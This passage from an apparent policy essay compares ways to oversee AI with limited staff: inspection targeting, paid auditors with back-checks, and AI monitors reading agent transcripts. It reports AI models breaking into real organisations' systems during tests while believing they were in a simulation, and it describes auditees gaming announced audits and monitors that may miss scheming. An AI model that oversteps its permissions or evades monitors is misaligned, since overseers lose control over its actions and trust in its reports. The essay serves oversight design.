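The 9 percent depends on a sizeable adjustment. Within four years of the draw, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the workplaces that the software picked, but also 28 percent of those it did not. The difference in injuries between the two groups was therefore only about 3.5 percent, and the researchers had to estimate the effect of an inspection from that. According to a summary by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the study, the preregistered analysis found a 4 percent reduction in injuries at inspected workplaces over four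 years, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). That estimate is conservative because it ignores the visits to the comparison group. Even so, at the researchers' value of about $53,500 per injury, preventing 0.8 injuries is worth more than twelve times the $3,400 that a visit cost OSHA.

How long the improvement lasts is also uncertain. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the programme's cutoffs. They found fewer injuries in the calendar year after an inspection cycle and no effect in later years. If they are right, inspectors have to return to dangerous sites often, which leaves fewer visits for new ones.

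### How much better OSHA could have chosen

Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by sending the same number of inspectors to other workplaces on its lists. They split the workplaces in the lottery into random halves and trained two programs on one half. A causal forest, which compares inspected and uninspected workplaces that resemble each other, estimated how much a visit would help each kind of workplace. Super Learner, which combines several prediction methods, forecast how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. Both used about two dozen kinds of information, including past injuries, size, industry, earlier complaints and a credit score.

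The researchers next ranked the workplaces in the other half and measured how much the random inspections had reduced injuries among those at the top of each ranking. This measurement uses actual injuries after a real lottery, so the result does not rest on the forecasts alone. They repeated the procedure with 250 different splits.

According to the passage that Conversable Economist quotes, inspecting the workplaces with the highest estimated benefit would have prevented 2.2 times as many injuries as OSHA's programme did. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many. But choosing the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years, which needs no machine learning, would have prevented 1.9 times as many. The published abstract makes slightly weaker claims. It gives "as much as twice as many" for targeting by estimated benefit and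 "nearly as many" for targeting by predicted injuries, and puts the value of either at up to $850 million over the decade.

Most of the gain therefore came from dropping OSHA's old criterion. The agency ranked workplaces by their injury rate in a single year, two years before the inspection list was drawn up. That is a weak guide because a generally safe workplace can have one bad year. The alternatives also rank by the number of injuries instead of the rate. This moves large workplaces up the list, where one visit can protect more people, and probably explains part of the improvement.

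The distinction between harm and benefit mattered much less than in the example of the foundry and the warehouse. In a check on the lists for 2007 to 2010, the harm rule did slightly better than the benefit rule, though both estimates had wide margins of error. At least among these workplaces, those with the most injuries also seem to have had the most injuries that an inspection could prevent. This helps a new inspectorate, which can predict harm long before it has enough random inspections to estimate benefit.

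These are still estimates of what OSHA could have done, and they cover only workplaces that were already dangerous. Average injury rates on the two lists were 12.8 and 7.0 per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 in the private sector as a whole. OSHA's more recent criteria only partly adopt the approach behind these estimates. Safety+Health's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program* reports that the agency selects workplaces by their 2023 injury rates and adds some whose rates rose from 2021 to 2023.

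### What inspectors know

OSHA's software gave its inspectors little say in where to go. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what a regulator can lose that way. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, which was run with an environmental regulator whose staff normally chose which plants to inspect. According to J-PAL's summary of the same title, the researchers randomly assigned 960 highly polluting plants to a treatment group of 481 and a comparison group of 479. Each treated plant was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. Staff could not direct these extra visits to the plants they suspected.

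The number of inspections more than doubled, yet compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits staff chose. When staff decided where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might go ten times to the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen in this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

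The threefold figure comes from simulations with a model that the researchers fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random visits achieved little. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Its staff chose which plants to inspect better than chance would have, and better measurements would have improved their choices further.

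The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has directly tested a formula against its own choices, whereas OSHA's study compared formulas with another formula and the Indian study compared inspectors with chance. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment* describes a model that predicts where inspectors will find severe violations of hazardous waste rules. Based on past records, its developers expected it to raise the share of successful inspections by 46 percent, but in a national field test against the EPA's own targets, it raised that share by 79 percent. E&E Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, a page by the University of Chicago group behind the model, reports an increase of 82 percent. It adds that the EPA doubted the model before the test but decided afterwards to use it nationwide.

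At the lower of these figures, 100 inspections find as many severe violators as 179 did before. This strongly supports the claim that choosing inspections better can be worth as much as hiring more inspectors. But the model chooses inspections to maximize findings, and 79 percent more findings does not necessarily mean 79 percent more pollution prevented.

An agency may also be unable to follow such a model fully. Hino, Benami and Brooks used past inspection records to predict which facilities would fail an inspection under the Clean Water Act. Regulators inspect less than 10 percent of the more than 300,000 facilities covered by the Act each year. Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018) reports that inspectors could find up to seven times as many violations if they always went to the facilities with the highest risk scores. With more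 realistic constraints, such as fixed state budgets and a minimum chance of inspection for every facility, they could find about twice as many. Inspectors may also ignore the scores. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed trial that would give EPA staff access to risk scores in stages and observe whether they use them.

### How targeting goes wrong

Targeting can weaken deterrence if firms learn how sites are chosen. Suppose an inspectorate makes 1,000 visits a year to 100,000 sites. If it chooses at random, every site has a 1 percent chance of a visit. If it chooses only among the 2,000 sites with the highest risk scores, each of these has a 50 percent chance and the other 98,000 have none. By Becker's condition, a firm that can work out that its site is among the 98,000 has no reason to comply.

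Johnson and colleagues looked for signs that firms reacted to OSHA's targeting and found none. Workplaces just above the cutoff for the primary list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than those just below it, but among workplaces that were not inspected, injuries in the following year were about the same on both sides. Firms' reported injury rates also did not bunch just under the cutoff. These findings offer limited reassurance because firms had little chance to react. OSHA told a firm that it was on the list only when the inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year.

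Fish vendors in Chile had more chance to learn. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran a randomised trial of audits of vendors who sold illegal fish, and sent mystery shoppers to check what was on sale. Audits on a predictable schedule worked less well than unpredictable ones. Very frequent audits also worked less well, because vendors learned faster how to get around them. AI companies employ people to study how regulators behave, so they will probably learn at least as quickly. A regulator could keep its exact scoring secret, but that would make it harder to show that it treats companies fairly.

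Targeting also creates gaps in the data, because a model trained on inspectors' findings has little information about the sites they never visit. The EPA's hazardous waste model was trained on data from about 2 percent of sites. It did better in the field than its developers expected, but it could just as easily have done worse. E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that the EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large producers of hazardous waste between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661 of them, or 85 percent. Compliance at the 1,328 they didn't inspect may be much better or much worse.

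A rule that relies on self-reported figures can also reward firms that underreport. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing which firms to inspect by injury rate sends inspectors to many compliant firms and misses dangerous ones that underreport injuries or have not yet had a serious accident.

Past enforcement can distort the model further. Suppose two industries have the same violation rate of 10 percent, but inspectors have made 900 visits to one and 100 to the other. They will have recorded 90 violations in the first and 10 in the second. A program that ranks industries by recorded violations will rate the first as nine times as risky and send inspectors back there, where they will record still more violations. Dividing violations by visits corrects this error, unless inspectors also searched harder in the first industry because they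 distrusted it. If they noticed 80 percent of violations there but 40 percent in the other, the first industry would still look twice as risky. Stanford News reports a related concern from Hino and colleagues, that a model could systematically direct oversight away from facilities in poor or minority areas.

Targeting inspections by injury rates can miss the risk of rare disasters. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The Chemical Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, found that the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, had focused on workplaces with high injury rates, which drew attention away from less frequent but catastrophic accidents. OSHA had inspected the refinery's process safety only once, in 1998, according to The Vindicator's *OSHA at fault in fatal blast at BP refinery, report says*, although it had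 also made narrower visits after accidents and complaints.

A better algorithm would not have solved this, because disasters are too rare to learn from. If one site in 10,000 has a disaster each year, 15 years of records on 1,000 sites will contain only one or two. The model has to learn instead from common injuries such as falls and cuts, which have different causes from a disaster like the overfilling of a tower with flammable liquid.

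### What a random reserve costs and teaches

The standard response to these problems is to choose some inspection sites at random, whatever their scores. Hino and colleagues recommend this, along with regularly retraining the model.

Suppose an inspectorate makes 1,000 visits a year and finds a violation on 30 percent of targeted visits and 10 percent of random ones. The table shows what it loses and gains as it reserves more visits for random selection. The last column assumes that 2 percent of all sites have a kind of violation that is absent from the model's data, and that an inspector who visits will recognise it.

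| Random visits | Violations found | Margin of error for the overall violation rate | Chance of finding the unknown kind at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | No estimate | Unknown |
| 50 | 290 | ±8 points | 64% |
| 100 | 280 | ±6 points | 87% |
| 200 | 260 | ±4 points | 98% |

With a 10 percent reserve, the inspectorate loses 20 findings out of 300. The real loss is probably smaller, since it would drop its least promising targeted visits first. In return, it gets a rough estimate of how common violations are overall and a good chance of discovering a problem that the model would have missed. Inspectors can also compare the random findings with the scores. If sites rated safe have as many violations as the others, the model is worthless outside the places covered by its data.

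A reserve of this size does much less to deter violations. If 100 random visits are spread over 100,000 sites, each low-scoring site has a 0.1 percent chance of a visit. At that probability, the penalty would have to be a thousand times the gain from a violation for random selection to keep such sites "on their toes", as Hino and colleagues suggest it could. Random visits are also unlikely to prevent rare disasters. If one site in 10,000 is heading for disaster, 100 random visits have a 1 percent chance of including such a site.

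OSHA's lottery drew only from workplaces with high injury rates, so it could not reveal dangers elsewhere, but random selection made it possible to measure what inspections achieve. An inspectorate that cannot visit all of its priority sites loses little by choosing among them at random. But even with more than 16,000 cases, Johnson and colleagues could only just distinguish the average effect from zero, so a regulator that visits a few hundred sites a year will wait a long time for reliable estimates of benefit.

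### Sorting AI deployments by what they can do

An AI regulator starts without the EPA's long inspection records or the Gujarat inspectors' local knowledge. Its early cases will come mostly from the large developers it has written to, so a model trained on those cases would have little data about anyone else. But even without past records, a regulator or developer can sort deployments by what each one can do.

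The properties that matter most when sorting agents by risk are reversibility, which is whether someone can undo an agent's actions, and reach, which is how many people, how much money or how many other systems the agent can affect before anyone stops it. This sorting depends on the agent's tools and permissions, whereas the AI Act's high-risk category depends mainly on purpose. An agent that drafts letters for a clerk to send belongs in a low tier even at a bank, and one that can delete a company's backups belongs in a high tier even if its assigned job is organizing files.

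Suppose the developer in the earlier example sorts its million daily cases into three tiers. Its ten reviewers draw their 400 cases at random within each tier and still notice half of the violations in the cases they draw.

| Tier | Example | Cases a day | Cases examined | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: irreversible and far-reaching | Sending large payments | 1,000 | 300 | 15% |
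| Middle: irreversible or far-reaching | Emailing one customer, changing prices in an online shop | 49,000 | 60 | 0.06% |
| Low: reversible and local | Editing a document that keeps its old versions | 950,000 | 40 | 0.002% |

Without tiers, the detection probability was 0.02 percent for every case, so sorting makes the same ten people 750 times as likely to catch a violation in the high tier and about a tenth as likely to catch one in the low tier. That is a good trade if the tiers are right. The 40 cases from the low tier act as the random reserve, and if reviewers keep finding serious harm there, they will know that the sorting is wrong.

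Sorting systems by what they can do also suits rare disasters, because an agent able to empty a bank account can be put in the high tier before any agent has done so. OSHA could have sorted refineries the same way, by the amount of flammable material on site instead of the number of minor injuries. But next-day review comes too late for irreversible actions, so reviewers would have to examine some of them before they take effect.

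A deployer that wants to avoid scrutiny can break up an action, for example by letting an agent make 500 payments of €100 instead of one of €50,000. The tier should therefore depend on what an agent can do in a day. Agents can also combine harmless powers into a dangerous one, for example if one can read confidential files and another can post on the internet. And a tier reflects only the permissions people meant to give. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face last summer were supposed to stay inside a test environment, where their permissions gave them almost no reach.

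Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use different tiers, based on who governs the agents that interact. One organisation may govern them all, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. With each step, the deployer can apply fewer of the necessary controls itself. An inspectorate could combine the two approaches by moving an agent up a tier if it deals with unknown agents, since nobody may be able to reverse what they do together.

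### Inspecting the shared model

Tiers help inspectors choose among deployments, but inspectors can also test the model that many deployments share. Suppose 100,000 deployments run on ten models, and an office has 5,000 working days a year. Inspecting one deployment takes five days, so the office can inspect 1,000 of them, or 1 percent. If its inspectors notice 80 percent of the serious faults in those deployments, they will find 0.8 percent of all serious faults. Testing one model thoroughly takes 500 days, so the office could instead test all ten. If 40 percent of serious faults originate in the models and the tests reveal half of those, the office will find 20 percent of all serious faults.

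The numbers are invented, but the result holds even if they change a lot. Testing the models finds more faults as long as more than 1.6 percent of faults originate in the models. It also does well under the benefit rule, because a developer that corrects its model can improve thousands of deployments at once. This is a strong argument for the EU's decision to give its central office powers over general-purpose models. A second test of the same model will find less than the first, so the advantage shrinks with repetition, but each new version needs testing again.

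Testing the model can show how readily it helps with a cyberattack, whether instructions hidden in a web page can redirect it, and how often it misreports its own work. But the model is only one part of an agent, and Reid and colleagues describe two others, the harness and the scaffold. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, and it may require a person to approve some steps. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services.

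Two insurers could run the same model and get very different agents. One lets its agent read claims and recommend payments for a clerk to approve. The other connects its agent to the company's bank account, sets no limit on payments and switches off the approval step because it slows down the work. Every test of the model would give the same result for both. Local settings can also change how well the model performs. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of their instructions and can lose track of long tasks, so a model that passed its tests in the developer's harness may fail in someone else's.

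Inspectors can close part of this gap by examining other shared components. Many deployers use a ready-made harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the open-source OpenClaw, and a change to one harness's default settings could affect many deployments. Inspectors could test these harnesses alongside the models and reserve site visits for the high tier.

Neither kind of test would reveal that the second insurer had switched off the approval step. The clerks who used to approve the payments already know. An inspector could find out by visiting, but the insurer might not be among the few that inspectors visit.

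## The case for outside auditors, incident reports and complaints

Supporters of the third view of sparse oversight argue that a small authority can extend its reach if paid auditors, the companies themselves and people with complaints do most of the monitoring, and the authority's staff test whether they tell the truth. This view relies on people like the clerks at the second insurer, who already know what an inspector would have to visit to find out.

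### Why anyone would tell the regulator

Regulators and customers have no use for an audit report they don't believe, so an auditor known for false reports should lose its business. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, in which case a reputation for leniency brings in more work than one for honesty. Whether auditors stay honest depends on how likely someone is to expose a false report.

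A company that must report its own incidents weighs the cost of reporting against the risk of hiding them. Suppose a report costs a developer $200,000 in legal work and lost customers, and the fine for hiding the incident is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act. Hiding the incident costs less on average if the regulator has less than a 20 percent chance of finding out. Mandatory reports therefore work best when somebody else could reveal the incident. A regulator can also lower the cost of reporting by being lenient with companies that report quickly.

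Employees who complain risk their jobs, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Suppose ten clerks know that their employer has switched off a safeguard, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If the employer replaces eight of the clerks with an agent, the chance falls to 10 percent. Employee complaints will become a weaker check as agents take over more of the work, because fewer people will witness violations.

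### The new duties for AI companies

Three American states have laws that use incident reports or outside audits to oversee the large developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require an annual independent audit from 2028.

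A short reporting deadline helps only once the developer knows about the incident. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither could have complained because neither had noticed anything. The scan also missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while assembling material for an outside investigator. If the deadline runs from discovery, a developer can meet it even when it learns of an incident more than six months late.

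The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the law probably did not require Anthropic to report any of the four break-ins.

A company's first account can also be wrong about the cause. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. A regulator that relied only on the July account would have misunderstood why the incidents happened.

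The EU's AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People who work for or with a model developer can use it to report suspected violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions. EU law has protected them against retaliation for such reports since August 2026. SB 53 protects only those employees of a developer whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Neither arrangement helps the insurer's clerks much, since they work for a deployer and would usually have to go to a national authority.

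### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where extra random inspections achieved little. Its pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and sends a report to both the plant and the regulator. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report.

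*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, so the plant could no longer choose its own. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The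 more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

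Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change was not due to better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. This figure is sensitive to a few very dirty plants, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time,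 compared with less than 10 percent for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency.

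The new system did not address plants that avoided auditing altogether. About 30 percent of plants filed no report in a given year under either system, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

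### How many back-checks are enough

A small AI authority could not repeat one audit in five, but fewer checks may be enough. If an auditor falsifies a share *f* of its reports, the chance that *n* random back-checks expose at least one false report is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, provided the back-checker recognises every false report it checks. For an auditor with many clients, this chance hardly depends on how many reports it files. The table shows how many back-checks give the authority a 95 percent chance of exposing a dishonest auditor, assuming 20 audit firms and five working days per back-check.

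| Share of reports falsified | Back-checks per auditor | Back-checks for 20 auditors | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 9 | 180 | 900 |
| 10% | 29 | 580 | 2,900 |
| 2% | 149 | 2,980 | 14,900 |

The office in the earlier example had 5,000 working days a year and could inspect 1,000 deployments itself. If it relied on 20 audit firms that examined 1,000 deployments each, coverage would be 20 times as high. The office could expose any firm that falsified a tenth of its reports and still have 2,100 days left for other work. This calculation is the strongest argument for the third view, and it applies to any task in which a few firms do the inspecting.

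Back-checking works less well against an auditor who lies only once, for its most valuable client. With 580 back-checks among 20,000 audits, a single false report has a 2.9 percent chance of being checked. If the lie keeps a client worth €50,000, then under Becker's condition exposure must cost the auditor at least €1.7 million to deter it. Losing its certificate might cost a large firm that much, but a small one could reopen under a new name.

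The authority should also choose the back-checks itself and keep them secret until they happen. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure to an auditor over 12 rounds. One version of the company knows the audit dates, reports honestly on those dates and overstates the figure by five percentage points the rest of the time. An auditor who announces the dates finds no discrepancy, even if the dates were drawn at random. Discrepancies appear when the auditor keeps the dates private.

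The simulated companies can also get exaggerated figures past the auditor by using small samples. Suppose a developer reports that a safeguard stops 50 percent of attacks when the true figure is 45 percent. Under the statistical test that Burnat and Davidson use, the margin of error is about 3 points if the developer's figure rests on 1,000 cases, so the auditor flags the exaggeration. With 100 cases, the margin is almost 10 points and the exaggeration passes. One remedy they test is flagging any figure based on fewer than 500 cases. Because the companies are invented, these experiments show which tricks can work but not how often real firms use them.

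AI back-checks would have one advantage over those in Gujarat, because a second examiner can read the same log as the first, whereas emissions can change in the days between an audit and a back-check. But the colleges had a legal limit and a standard method of measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that neither exists yet for the risk that people lose control of AI. Developers do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, therefore worries that talk of auditing is premature. The objection is convincing for that risk, but it does not apply to simpler matters, such as whether a deployer keeps its logs or requires approval for large payments.

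### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot examine every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that taking this work back would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this authority, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them.

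Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement to settle a criminal charge, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

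A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of the authorised employees had known about safety concerns but had not told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

Delegation had coexisted with a very good safety record for decades, so the crashes don't prove that it must fail. But it had a more severe form of the weakness in Gujarat's old system, because the people doing the checking depended on the company for their salaries and careers. Random back-checks might not have helped, because an FAA engineer who re-examined an early safety analysis could have found it correct for the weaker version of the software. The FAA needed to learn that the design had changed and to have enough experts of its own to see why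 this mattered. An AI authority would face the same difficulty whenever a developer updates a model or a deployer gives an agent new permissions after the audit.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is probably the most developed example of outside auditing in AI. Its terms changed a great deal within a few months. For an evaluation published on 1 September of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received no payment, had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

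Anthropic has since loosened its control. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

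In September, Anthropic announced a separate agreement under which METR would independently investigate the four break-ins, with access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. It has finished a similar investigation at OpenAI, of the attack on Hugging Face. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out in August and was the work of two METR employees and one contractor.

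METR has disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. In November, METR assessed the same part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A regulator that had only the company's report would not have known about this disagreement.

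However, outsiders cannot readily judge who is right. METR stated its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list in general terms the evidence it could not discuss.

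Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it points to a problem that will persist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four developers, and redactions removed little that mattered to its conclusions. But evaluators with an employee's access see more, and much of it is too sensitive to publish, so the public has to rely more on the auditor's word as access improves. One solution is to send the unredacted version to a public authority that is bound to secrecy. Gujarat's auditors filed their full reports with the regulator, and the AI Office already has the power to demand documents from developers.

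### Who chooses, who pays and who is qualified

Anthropic chose METR and can decide whether to continue the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has only authority that Anthropic could revoke, and is too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticisms of both risk reports are evidence that these ties have not made it lenient. They do not resolve the concern about authority, because an auditor that can be dismissed has a reason to be cautious in its criticism even if nobody threatens it.

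Money is a more obvious problem with Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. Gujarat's plants also chose and paid their auditors, but the law there specified what to measure.

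Under the AI Act, the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to its source code. According to Lawfare, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 1 percent of its turnover or €7.5 million. These experts would answer to the office rather than the developer, which is close to the Gujarat reform. Developers could pay for the evaluations through a common fund, so the money need not come from taxpayers. At $500,000 per evaluator, the $200 million or more that Anthropic plans to spend each year would pay for at least 400 evaluators it had not picked.

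Finding 400 qualified people would be harder. Lawfare describes the pool of outsiders able to evaluate the most advanced models as even smaller than the AI Office's safety unit. If each of the roughly 30 developers the office has written to needed a team of six, as at Anthropic, they would need about 180 evaluators in total, two and a half times the office's enforcement staff. Many people with the right skills already work for the developers.

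There are far more deployers, but auditing them takes less specialised knowledge. An ordinary auditor can check whether an insurer's AI agent needs approval for a large payment, whether the limits on its account match the company's policy, and whether the logs are complete. A back-checker can repeat each of these checks. New York City already requires deployers of hiring software to get outside bias audits. A broader audit law could start with the deployments that can do the most damage, and have the authority assign the auditors from the beginning, before companies get used to choosing their own.

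## The case for AI review of everything, with people handling the alarms

Even honest auditors look at a deployment only a few times a year. Supporters of the fourth view would have AI systems read every transcript and pass only the suspicious ones to people. A factory would need an inspector beside every machine to get the same coverage, but an AI monitor only has to read the agents' logs.

Having AI review everything would require far fewer people. Suppose a service produces 10 million transcripts a month, a person needs ten minutes to review one, and each reviewer works 150 hours a month. Reading everything would take about 11,000 reviewers. If an AI monitor reads everything and flags one transcript in a thousand, about 11 reviewers are enough. AI can already read on this scale. Anthropic used it to search about 481 million old transcripts for further break-ins. But this approach protects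 the public only if the monitor rarely misses harmful transcripts, and it would need more reviewers if the monitor often flagged harmless ones.

### From transcript to human decision

These systems usually work in stages. A cheap model reads all or a sample of the transcripts and flags any that look suspicious. A stronger model examines those more closely and scores how severe the problem seems. Cases above a certain score go to a person, who can dismiss the case, investigate it, suspend an account or shut down an agent.

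Anthropic's (2026) policy page still includes an October 2024 plan for such a system, in which the small model Claude 3 Haiku might scan the traffic and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would analyse anything suspicious. The main reason for using stages is cost. Suppose an average transcript has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a strong monitor costs $5 per million tokens. Reading 10 million transcripts a month would cost $2.5 million. A weak monitor at 25 cents per million tokens could read them all for $125,000, and if it passed on 2 percent, the strong monitor would add only $50,000. The drawback is that the strong monitor would never read a suspicious transcript that the weak one failed to pass on.

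The monitor can check an action before it runs or review it afterwards. A check beforehand can stop a payment or a deletion, but it has to be quick and can judge only by what the agent has done so far. A later review can take more time and compare many transcripts. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's report.

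### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described an AI monitor that reads 99.9 percent of the traffic from the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It sees everything the agent saw, along with the agent's reasoning and actions, and sends the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes.

Over five months the monitor read tens of millions of transcripts, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 30,000 transcripts, or about 200 a month. One person spending ten minutes on each alert could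 review a month's worth in a week.

These figures show that the number of alarms can be manageable, but they are much weaker evidence that the monitor misses little. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, and some they had not reported. But employees can report only what they notice, and a monitor is most useful for finding what they overlook. The lack of top-level alerts could mean that no model schemed, or that the monitor failed to recognise scheming.

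OpenAI's monitor reviews actions only after they happen, though SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version could eventually check them beforehand. The figures cover only coding agents used by one company's staff. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face that summer were taking part in an evaluation, and a good record in everyday coding is weak evidence of how models behave in evaluations.

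### Anthropic's sampling rates

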